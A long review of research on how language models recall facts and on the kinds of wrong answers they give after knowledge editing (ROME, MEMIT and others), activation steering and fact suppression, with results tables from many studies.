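In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested recall when the prompt supplies one strong rival to the correct answer. They told a model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital, and repeated this for almost 63,000 combinations of country and false capital. In Pythia 1.4B, they found one attention head, at layer 15, that strongly promoted the memorised city. When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt in 88% of cases and the memorised one in only 4%. Reversing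 a single source of support can therefore turn a correct answer into a specific wrong one, though the result doesn't show which city the model would have given if the prompt hadn't supplied a rival. Yu and colleagues also found that models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that were common in the training data, so the same intervention may cause errors for some subjects and not others.

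### When the relation and the subject take control

If the final position receives the relation before the subject, intervening there at different depths should cause different errors. Agarwal tested this in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-2, using eight families of fill-in prompts. Three covered capitals, official languages and chemical symbols. The other five covered past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites and comparatives, with a word serving as the subject.

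The main experiment patches the final position at every second layer. The test for control by the relation uses a donor prompt with the same subject and a different relation. Agarwal copies the vector from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is", and the patch succeeds if the model answers "French". The test for control by the subject uses the donor prompt "The capital of Japan is", and the patch succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo". Control begins at the first tested layer where the success rate exceeds 0.4 both at that layer and at the next tested one.

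| Model | Number of layers | Relation control begins | Subject control begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the subject, a gap of 31% to 44% of the model's depth. The order is more reliable than the size of the gap, which depends on the chosen threshold and shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers at 0.5. The relation came first in every model at all four thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

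The patch could also have produced "French" by copying a finished answer from the donor. Agarwal checked this with a donor about the language of Japan. At the layers where the effect was strongest, 79% to 86% of answers applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject, as "French" does, and at most 11% were copies like "Japanese". So in the middle layers, the patch mostly supplied the relation, and the model retrieved the language of France itself.

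In the same arrangement, where the donor differs in both subject and relation, the typical result was "French" in the middle layers and "Japanese" in the late ones. The switch came close to the layer where subject control had begun. The late result needs some caution because, in the last layers, vectors from unrelated prompts also replaced the answer in 92% to 97% of cases at their peak. A patch there can therefore replace the answer almost regardless of what it contains. Unrelated prompts produced the relation errors in at most 3% of cases.

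Information about the subject is available from the start, but it sits at the subject's token and reaches the final position late. Agarwal patched the subject's own token in 83 pairs of prompts to test whether the subject takes control late because the model hasn't yet identified it. In the early and middle layers, copying the vector at "Japan" over the one at "France" changed the answer to the donor's in 90% to 100% of cases, while patches at the final position worked in only about 2.4%. In the late layers, patches at the final position succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases, and those at the subject's token in 2% to 4%.

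In a steering test, Agarwal computed relation directions and subject directions from average differences between prompts, then added them in the middle or late layers. The table gives the share of prompts on which steering produced the intended answer.

| Model | Relation, middle | Relation, late | Subject, middle | Subject, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
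| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Phi-2 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Subject steering fits the staged account well, since it worked poorly in the middle layers and much better in the late ones. Relation steering fits less well, because it remained effective in the late layers of every model and worked better there in Phi-2. The answer "French" is therefore poor evidence that a disturbance occurred in the middle of the model. The answer "Tokyo" by itself is also poor evidence of where a disturbance occurred, because either an early change at the subject's token or a late change at the final position can produce it.

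In these experiments, the type of error was much better evidence of whether the subject or the relation had changed than of which layer was disturbed. Knowing the position as well helps identify the layer. If a disturbance at the final position switches the answer to another country's capital, it is much more likely to be in a late layer than a middle one.

Agarwal suggests that edits at different depths might affect different stages of recall, but did not test weight edits. ROME makes its edit at the subject's last token, so the patches at that token, which changed the answer even in early layers, are the closest comparison. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were short sentences that all named the relation before the subject. Each patch inserted a coherent alternative, such as the vector for Japan. A lesion or a negative steering vector supplies no alternative, so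 the errors may be less orderly.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order in tasks with fixed options. In Pythia 6.9B, the valid options, such as the letters A to D, rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model chose among them later. The researchers also copied vectors from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into the lettered task. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched a late one, it answered "positive" or "negative". There were only a few options, and examples in the prompt had already shown them, so selecting among them may be easier than selecting among capitals. Psychologists have proposed a roughly similar two-stage process for how people retrieve words.

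Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, provides a clear example of an error that begins with the subject. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how it finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". It retrieved the capital correctly, but for the wrong state. As with "Lisbon" for Spain, the answer alone doesn't show this, and the researchers knew the cause only because they had swapped the features.

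### Several paths to the same answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that a fact usually doesn't depend on one fixed series of layers, which makes the staged account less useful for diagnosis. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

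One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The researchers first froze the subject's vector at each layer in turn, so that all later layers received the same vector. On average, the models still gave the right answer when the vector was frozen at about layer 5 or later in Llama and layer 8 or later in Qwen. The researchers then skipped as many layers as they could, working forwards from the start. Each skipped layer received vectors from a similar prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, so the skipped layers could not supply "German".

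The remaining layers form a minimal path, so the answer fails if any of them is removed. These paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector. At least one layer was skipped in 33% of the Llama paths and 79% of the Qwen paths. When the researchers let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a second path for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. The second paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. The search always took the largest possible jump, so it probably missed other paths.

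These findings are evidence against the idea that a single layer holds each fact, but they fit the proposed order of steps. Even the second paths in Llama 3.1 8B ended, on average, before layer 20, where Agarwal found that the subject starts to control the final position in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The redundancy is mostly within the step that enriches the subject.

Diagnosis is still difficult if a second path can replace a damaged one, because a correct answer after a lesion doesn't show that the damaged layer was irrelevant. Damage to different layers may also produce the same error. Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether models use second paths in ordinary runs or only when an experimenter blocks the first.

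Models also differ in which components process the subject. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models. GPT models and most LLaMA models relied mainly on early feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and their derivatives, restoring early attention at the same token had a large effect.

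The tests gave conflicting results on how much the Qwen models depend on this attention. Severing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated in Qwen2.5 1.5B reduced the recovered probability by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding feed-forward layer. Yet blocking the outputs of several early attention layers greatly reduced the number of subject-related tokens. Choe and colleagues plausibly attribute the mismatch to information that travels around a single severed attention layer. There were also exceptions within model families. LLaMA 3.2 3B lost most when the researchers blocked early attention, and one Qwen-based model gave inconsistent results. An early feed-forward layer may therefore contribute more to recall in one model than in another, so the same damage may cause different errors.

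Another difficulty is that the object of many facts changes over time. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. Both fit the subject and the relation, so the model has to use the date to select the correct one.

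In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, knockout experiments showed that information about the year took two routes. It reached the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers, and it reached the final position directly from the middle layers onwards. The researchers then copied the subject's vector from a run with one year into a run with another. This raised the logit of the object for the copied year, lowered that of the competing object, and hardly changed those of objects from other years. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other subjects, recovered at most about a quarter of the effect, so the year had changed what the vector represented about this particular subject.

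The effects of the two routes roughly add up, much like the subject and relation scores of Chughtai and colleagues. When the researchers opened one route at a time, the separate gains summed to within 5% of the joint gain in three models and within 7% in the fourth. Among the prompts that at least one route helped, each route helped on its own in 73% to 82%. Damage to one route may therefore weaken an answer without changing it. The balance between the routes also depended on the relation. The subject route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for political offices but only 20% to 46% for sports teams, so damage to the other route could affect questions about footballers more than questions about ministers.

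A same-subject substitution doesn't always mean that the model lost the relation. For example, a model that gives "Juventus" as Ronaldo's club in 2010 correctly answers with a club, and one he played for in another year, but fails to use the date correctly. An edit similarly makes an old and a new object compete for the same subject and relation, although Niwa and colleagues did not study edited models.

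Their results also support the extraction step in newer models. They selected the attention heads whose attention changed most with the relation and removed what those heads read from the subject's last token. This changed the top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for random heads with contributions of similar size. However, all prompts put the year first. The subject's tokens can only get information from earlier words, so the route through the subject can't work in this form if the year comes at the end.

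### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the plausible ideas that an edit works best where causal tracing finds the fact and that a successful edit confirms the location. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, it compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that the edit achieved.

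The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within that range still changed them.

Part of the explanation may be that ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried fine-tuning, MEMIT, and edits meant to erase or strengthen a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It came closest to being useful when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

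Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information accumulated by other layers, so many layers could hold a fact even if only some actually do. Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation, that an edit works by changing a necessary step in processing the subject, wherever the fact is stored. On either view, causal tracing can correctly identify where an unedited model carries a fact but still be a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

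The same finding means that a model's answer to the edited question may not show which layer was changed. For example, edits to layer 5 and layer 21 could both make a model answer "London" for the capital of France. The two edits might still produce different wrong answers to other questions. Hase and colleagues tested related subjects, but they measured only the change in the inserted answer's probability, so their scores don't show which other answers appeared.

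## Wrong answers recorded in edited models

For each of six combinations of model and editing method, Cohen and colleagues labelled the answers to 200 test questions that the model failed after an edit. "No effect" means the model still gave the original object, and "abstaining" means it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery". "Noise" covers both wrong objects and unrelated text.

| Model | Editing method | No effect | Abstaining | Noise |
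|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 XL | In-context | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | In-context | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA 7B | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | In-context | 11% | 71% | 18% |

The researchers used only edits that had worked on the edited question itself, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so gaps in its original knowledge explain few of these failures. In every row, at least 68% of the failures were abstentions or noise, which Cohen and colleagues group together as erroneous changes to the model's knowledge. Abstentions outnumbered noise in four of the six rows, so wrong answers were less common than that figure suggests.

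In the two larger models, ROME produced more noise and in-context editing produced more abstentions. The in-context prompt begins with "Imagine that", which may make "unknown" a more natural continuation. The abstentions after ROME are harder to explain, because the edit has nothing to do with not knowing. Perhaps the altered subject vector resembles that of an unfamiliar entity, but the labels aren't enough to confirm this.

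We can't calculate the share of related substitutions from these figures, because a wrong city, a true but irrelevant fact about the subject and a string of unrelated words all count as noise. Later studies give better numbers, but mostly for the inserted answer and the old one, the two wrong answers that the experimenter can name in advance.

### The inserted answer in the wrong place

Suppose an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in New York. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the edited subject appears in a prompt about something else. One test asks for an unrelated property of the subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is". Another states the new fact and then asks about a different subject: "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". They used 1,683 facts and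 edited one at a time.

After ROME edits to GPT-J, the inserted answer was more probable than the true one in 88% of the questions about other properties and 70% of the questions about other subjects. Before the edits, the figures were 20% and 38%. Part of the effect on other subjects is ordinary copying from the prompt. Without the sentence about the Eiffel Tower in the prompt, the unedited model gave "New York" a higher probability than the true answer for the Louvre in only 18% of cases. The sentence therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points, and the edit for another 32. When the prompt didn't mention the edited subject, the edit made almost no difference.

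In the first test, the inserted answer, "New York", beats the true one even though it isn't a colour and so is the wrong type of answer. This fits the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, in which some attention heads promote the same properties of a subject regardless of the question. ROME also writes its fact in very strongly, giving the inserted answer an average probability of 99.4% on the edited question, while true answers about neighbouring subjects averaged about 6%. A contribution that large could easily outweigh the relation's. People with aphasia sometimes make a similar error, called perseveration, in which they repeat an earlier word where it no longer fits, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish a common cause.

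Wang and colleagues then looked for the step where the intrusion arises. They ran the edited model on a test prompt, saved its internal states and copied some of them into the unedited model, the reverse of the usual repair experiment. In the test with the Louvre, the edit lowered the probability of the true answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying the feed-forward outputs of six neighbouring layers alone lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and copying attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74. The feed-forward effect was strongest near the edited layer, as expected. The attention effect came from the middle and upper layers, where heads normally extract a property of the subject.

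These two effects overlap, since altered attention outputs may just carry the altered content of the subject's vector. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the attention weights. An edit to the Eiffel Tower's vector can also change how strongly later heads attend to it, a change they call attention drift. They took the head in each layer whose attention to the edited subject had grown most, and added up these increases. The sum correlated with the probability of the inserted answer at 0.55 in the Louvre test and 0.53 in the test of other properties. Drift towards other tokens correlated less strongly.

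A patching test gives stronger evidence than the correlations. The researchers saved the attention weights of the unedited model and used them in ten consecutive layers of the edited one, leaving the edited feed-forward weights in place. This lowered the probability of the inserted answer by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other, relative to its value in the unpatched edited model, and raised the probability of the true answer in both. Attention drift therefore causes a good part of the intrusion, although some remains when the drift is corrected.

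Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, adds a penalty to the search for the new value vector:

total loss = editing loss + γ Σ KL(w ‖ w′)

Here w and w′ are a head's attention weights from the final position, before and during the edit, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum includes only heads that attend to the subject more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. Penalizing every head worked less well, which suggests that some attention drift is harmless or even necessary for the edit.

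The table shows how often the true answer was more probable than the inserted one.

| Model | Test | Unedited | ROME | ROME with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Other properties | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-J | Other subjects | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Other properties | 92.7% | 29.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Other subjects | 64.3% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | Other properties | 83.8% | 15.1% | 34.9% |
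| GPT-NeoX | Other subjects | 58.3% | 8.8% | 35.0% |

The penalty reduced success on reworded versions of the edited question by about three percentage points. Results on questions about other properties of the subject were still far from normal, which is consistent with a value vector that still promotes "New York" whenever an attention head reads it.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call the wider problem Editing Overfit, meaning that an edited model gives the inserted answer a disproportionately high probability on questions that need a different one. They attribute it to the usual way of editing, in which the model learns a direct link from a subject and relation to an object from very few examples. Their benchmark, EVOKE, includes questions that need several steps of reasoning, prompts with a distracting opening and questions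 about unrelated subjects. They found overfitting across the common editing methods, and general techniques for reducing overfitting helped little.

EVOKE is more useful for classifying errors than most benchmarks. *REACT* (2025) describes EVOKE's measures as including the probabilities of the correct answer, the original answer and the inserted answer. When these three answers differ, any remaining probability belongs to other outputs. However, the main overfitting score again compares only the inserted answer with the correct one.

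Models that read images can learn a wrong link in a similar way. In the tests described earlier, an edit meant to change the name a model gives to a photo of Joe Biden also made it answer text-only questions about Biden's name with "Donald Trump". Wu and colleagues trace this to a confusion between which person a picture shows and how one named person relates to another. Instead of changing the link from the picture to a person, the editing methods learn a link from the name Biden to the name Trump. This gives the required answer for the photo but also affects questions without one.

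If this explanation is right, an edit restricted to the early processing of the image should cause fewer intrusions, and Wu and colleagues identify such edits as a promising direction. Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* that multimodal evaluations overstate success because they check for side effects with random or very dissimilar inputs. For example, a test with a photo of a bicycle would be unlikely to show what the model now says about Biden.

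### The old answer coming back

Reversion is easiest to see in questions that use an edited fact as an intermediate step. If an edit changes the US president from Obama to Biden, the president's wife should change from Michelle Obama to Jill Biden. A model may name Biden correctly and still answer "Michelle" to the longer question. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, suspected that the old fact remains in a weakened form. They measured how much of it remained from the logit of the old object on the edited question:

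retain score = (z(old) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits. They edited GPT-J with ROME and tested it on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four steps. The higher the retain score, the more often the model gave the old final answer, and the less often it gave the new one.

This correlation could partly reflect differences between well-known and obscure facts, so the researchers also changed the edit. Their method, KELE, adds a term to the search for the value vector. This term lowers the old object's logit while it ranks near the top. The figures below are averages over three prompt styles. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

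| GPT-J | New answer | Old answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.5% | 35.2% | 59.3% |
| ROME | 14.6% | 18.4% | 67.0% |
| KELE | 24.0% | 13.0% | 63.0% |

Erasing the old object reduced reversions and made the new answer more common, which supports the explanation. But reversions were only a small part of the failures. After a ROME edit, about two-thirds of the answers were neither old nor new. The edit didn't cause most of these, because multi-step questions were already hard for GPT-J, which gave neither answer 59% of the time before the edit. The edit seems to have raised the share of such answers by about eight percentage points, but the scores don't show what those answers were.

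Conversation can also bring back the old answer. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, made 50 successful edits to Llama 2 7B Chat with MEMIT and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each edited fact through related topics. In 38% of the dialogues, the edited model first gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22%, it denied the new answer but settled on neither answer. One edit changed the author of *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. In that dialogue, the model correctly recalled that Dawkins is a biologist and then became inconsistent about who wrote the novel.

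The conflict sometimes extended to whether the person existed. In 16% of the dialogues, the model called a real entity fictional. For example, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by Elizabeth Banks. Human annotators found obvious invented content in 78% of the dialogues, but there is no matching figure for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of this content the edit caused.

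Ma and colleagues also varied the prompt systematically. After ROME edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 99.9% of answers to the original wording were correct. With an equivalent wording, accuracy fell to 74.7%, but the reported rate of reversion to the old object was only 2.2%. At least 23% of answers therefore matched neither the new object nor the old one. Some of these may have been correct answers in an unexpected form, but the low reversion rate is still surprising.

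When the researchers put a passage about the subject before the question and replaced the subject's name in the question with a pronoun, accuracy fell to 21.3% and the reversion rate rose sharply to 34.9%. A likely reason is that ROME ties the new value to a token in the subject's name, which still appeared in the passage but not in the question. When a user expressed doubt about the new answer, the reversion rate reached 40.7%, although one of the two prompts used to express doubt also suggested the old answer.

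### Errors that affect the whole subject

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* also describes an edit that changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia. The model wrote that Guimard was born in Russia, as intended, but then described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. In a separate passage about a related person, it still described the original Guimard, so the edit had in effect created a second man with the same name. A one-word test would have counted the edit as a success because the model gave the new birthplace.

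Other passages mixed the old and new facts. One said that Nintendo created the iPod, and in the next sentence that Apple did. Another placed the Dawa River in Malta but said it flowed into a river in Somalia. After an edit changed Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, a related passage also described her teacher as Polish, although the new fact didn't require this. This last error is an intrusion of a property associated with the inserted answer rather than the answer itself, so a search for the word "Poland" might miss it.

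Such drift might come from the text rather than the edited weights. Once a model has written that Milan is in Japan, Tokyo becomes a more natural topic for the next sentence. In-context editing is a rough check, because it puts the false statement in the prompt of an unchanged model. Passages about the edited subject from Llama 2 7B Chat were rated on a seven-point scale for agreement with facts that should have stayed the same. They averaged 3.5 without an edit, 3.4 after in-context editing, and 1.9 after ROME. So a false statement in the text doesn't seem enough to cause most of the drift. The comparison is imperfect because the in-context edits were less successful and the ratings came from a trained model rather than human readers.

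Edits to the same subject can also damage each other. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 editable facts each. With ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET, edits did worse when they shared a subject than when each had its own. In sequences of edits, the first edit was damaged far more if the last edit concerned the same subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods showed little difference, but their edits were less successful to begin with.

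The ROME rule shows why this happens. Let k be the subject's key. After the first edit, the matrix returns v₁ for k, so W₁k = v₁. A second edit to the same subject uses nearly the same key, so the factor s(k) is close to 1:

W₂k ≈ W₁k + (v₂ − W₁k) = v₂

The second value replaces the first. If v₁ encodes that LeBron James plays for the Warriors and v₂ encodes that he is English, the first edit lasts only if v₂ also happens to encode his new team, which the search for v₂ does not directly require. When Duan and colleagues used MEMIT on GPT-J, the cosine similarity between keys for the same subject approached 1, as predicted, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

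The paper's diagram of the problem shows James playing for Phoenix after the two edits, which is neither his old team nor the inserted one. That would be a same-type substitution, but the diagram is an illustration, not a recorded output. The experiments measured how well the first edit survived but did not count the answers that replaced it.

### Changed knowledge or a shortcut

The errors so far could all come from edits that work but affect more than they should. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that a successful edit may install a shortcut from the subject to a string of text and leave the model's knowledge of the fact largely unchanged.

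The researchers tested nine editing methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits per dataset. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then asked the edited model to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After MEMIT edits from the multiple-edit version of CounterFact, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the inserted answer to 98.2% of ordinary questions and 69.4% of negated ones.

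This result needs a baseline from the unedited model. Before the edit, "is not English" would have been a true and natural thing to write about Darrieux, so not all of the high rate of "English" after "not" is damage from the edit.

The reverse experiment is more convincing. The researchers edited in the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, then asked what it is. "French" should still have been the answer, but MEMIT made the model give the excluded object (here, "English") in 81.5% of cases. The design of the edit helps explain this. The edit changes the vector at "Darrieux", before the model has reached "is" or "is not", so the altered value is the same in both cases. Only later processing could use the negation, and the search that chose the value favored making "English" more likely either way.

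Liu and colleagues overstate the failure under negation when they call it a complete collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, edited versions of Llama 3 gave the inserted answer to 65% to 78% of ordinary questions but only 4% to 8% of negated ones, so later layers can evidently use the word "not" in some conditions. The reverse experiment still went badly on this dataset, with rates between 34% and 56%.

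In another test, the model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct produced the inserted answer 93.4% of the time but accepted the corresponding statement as true only 37.3% of the time. On Wiki-Counterfact, the figures were 58.0% and 13.6%. An unedited model would presumably reject these statements, so the old fact still seems to determine the edited model's judgement. The model might also tend to answer "false" in general, which a control using true statements about unedited facts could detect.

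An edit may make "English" the most likely next word without changing the other answers that depend on Darrieux's mother tongue. This is consistent with the retained logits in the multi-step experiments and with the model that still recognised Biden under another name. It also makes errors harder to use as evidence of how a model normally retrieves facts, because an intrusion may depend more on how the edit was written.

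To limit such damage, Zhang, Ye and colleagues proposed Learn the Inference, which trains an edit to imitate how an unedited model uses a new fact supplied in the prompt. They reported that it reduces overfitting. Liu and colleagues tested a MEMIT version. With Llama 3 on CounterFact, it lowered the rate at which the model gave the inserted answer to negated questions from 69.4% to 66.9%, and in the reverse experiment from 81.5% to 75.6%. With Qwen, the rate on negated questions fell further, from 72.2% to 52.2%, but some of this apparent improvement came from edits that no longer worked, as success on ordinary questions also fell, from 93.4% to 65.0%.

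*REACT* computes a direction for the change of belief and adds it to the hidden states only when a separate classifier classifies the question as one that calls for the edit. The method reduced overfitting on nearly all of EVOKE's measures and kept a balanced performance on the ordinary tests. This gate is a sensible way to stop "New York" appearing as a colour, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, because the edit is still a shortcut on the questions where it applies. To meet the objection, an edited model would have to use the new fact correctly in negations, judgements and longer chains of reasoning. KELE's 24% on multi-step questions is an improvement but still falls well short of that.

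### Intrusions and third answers

Intrusion is the best-measured error after an edit, followed by reversion. Subject replacement, blended names, omissions and breakdowns also appear in recorded outputs, but mostly as examples or under labels that cover other things too. There are no separate counts in these experiments for same-type and same-subject substitutions, the two classes most closely tied to stages of recall.

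This could mean that such errors are rare or that the scores don't measure them. In the test of the Eiffel Tower's other properties, the inserted answer had an average probability of 48.4% and the true answer 3.3%. The remaining 48.3% went to continuations that the score doesn't count. Many of these may be harmless, such as "a" or "the", since even the unedited model gave the true answer an average probability of only 8.8%. In natural language, it is hard to separate the errors from the harmless continuations.

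An experiment with artificial facts avoids this difficulty. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on facts about 200 invented entities and 50 relations. Every fact was three tokens long, and the models learned about 99% of them. They then edited single facts with ROME and tested the models on the other facts about the same subject.

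They reported how often the original object remained more probable than the inserted one, and how often the model still gave the original object as its answer. If the original was more probable than the inserted object but the model gave neither, a third answer must have been more probable than both. Subtracting the second score from the first therefore gives a minimum rate of third answers. The share of cases in which the inserted object was more probable than the original gives a maximum rate of intrusions.

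| Type of fact network | Layers | Original answer kept | Third answer, at least | Intrusion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even connections | 6 | 57.2% | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| Even connections | 12 | 39.6% | 50.2% | 10.2% |
| Even connections | 24 | 35.9% | 48.1% | 16.0% |
| A few highly connected entities | 6 | 47.6% | 35.1% | 17.3% |
| A few highly connected entities | 12 | 24.8% | 57.4% | 17.8% |
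| A few highly connected entities | 24 | 16.5% | 32.4% | 51.1% |

In four of the six models, third answers outnumbered intrusions even on these cautious bounds. In the other two, the bounds don't show whether they did. The calculation assumes that any of an entity's five names counted as keeping the original, as in the test of learning. Otherwise, some third answers could be the right entity under another name.

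A pairwise score would have missed most of this damage. In the 12-layer model with highly connected entities, the original object still scored higher than the inserted one in 82% of cases, but the model had lost the correct answer in 75% of them. Every model retained facts about other subjects with the same relation at least 99% of the time, so the damage was largely confined to the edited subject.

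Facts about that subject were more likely to change if their relations were similar to the edited one. Takahashi and colleagues also suggest that a small shift can more easily turn one object into another where many objects lie close together. This could plausibly cause substitutions, but the measured differences in density were mostly small, and in one model they were in the opposite direction.

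These results suggest that intrusions dominate the literature partly because researchers know which word to look for. They don't show that third answers dominate in ordinary language models, because the artificial models were tiny, their facts had no context beyond a subject and relation, and ROME was the only editing method used. In Wang and colleagues' much larger models, the high probability of the inserted answer is good evidence that intrusion is common whenever the edited subject is in the prompt.

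The artificial facts also can't show which kind of substitution occurred. The invented entities had no types, so a wrong object could not be identified as a city like "Rome" or a language like "French". For real facts, researchers could use the Eiffel Tower test to count each kind if they kept every generated answer and checked it against the subject's other properties. If the question asked for the tower's architect, "Paris" would be a same-subject substitution, "Frank Lloyd Wright" would be a same-type substitution, and "New York" would be an intrusion.

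## Wrong answers recorded in steered models and after facts are suppressed

Unlike an edit, steering often doesn't specify a new answer. An experimenter can add a concept to a model's activations, suppress a fact in them, or replace the vector that represents an entity, and the type of wrong answer depends on which method is used. An added concept tends to appear as an intrusion in answers where it doesn't belong. When a fact is suppressed, the model produces another answer that the experimenter hasn't specified, so substitutions like "Rome" for "Paris" should be most common in this case.

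### Pushing a concept in

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the company released briefly in May 2024. Its researchers had found a feature that was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they turned the feature up, replies began to focus on the bridge. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted one of its recipes, in which the cook wipes off any fog and pours warm chocolate over the bridge. The sentences are grammatical and the steps are in a sensible order, but the bridge appears where the food should be.

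*Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a blog post from the UCSF NeuroAI Lab in the same period, compares such replies to a language disorder. Its author presented hand-picked examples to another model, Claude 3 Opus, as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient and asked for a diagnosis. The answer included perseveration and semantic paraphasia (using a related but wrong word), with grammar and fluency preserved. This is weak evidence because the framing almost guaranteed a clinical answer. Semantic paraphasia is also a doubtful label for the recipe, because a bridge is unrelated in meaning to the food it replaces.

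Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three small models along single features at varying strengths. One feature in Qwen3 1.7B seemed to represent chatbots' disclaimers about being an AI. The table shows how often the model gave a disclaimer when asked questions such as "Are you sentient?" For scale, the running vector at the steered layer has an average length of about 1,577.

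| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the feature simply meant "disclaimer", adding more of it should not have removed the disclaimers. At +500 the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B switched more cleanly. At a strength of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies, and replies that spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. One other feature's effect grew steadily over most of the range. Another also seemed to switch at the highest strength, but 88.9% of those replies were word loops or scrambled text.

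It can be hard to tell a different answer from a breakdown. Standard checks for loops and very short replies flagged none of the Qwen replies steered at +500, but only 12 of 96 had no repeated five-word sequences and a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Bigelow and colleagues could not have seen this problem in the smooth S-shaped switch they found, because they measured only the probabilities of the allowed answers.

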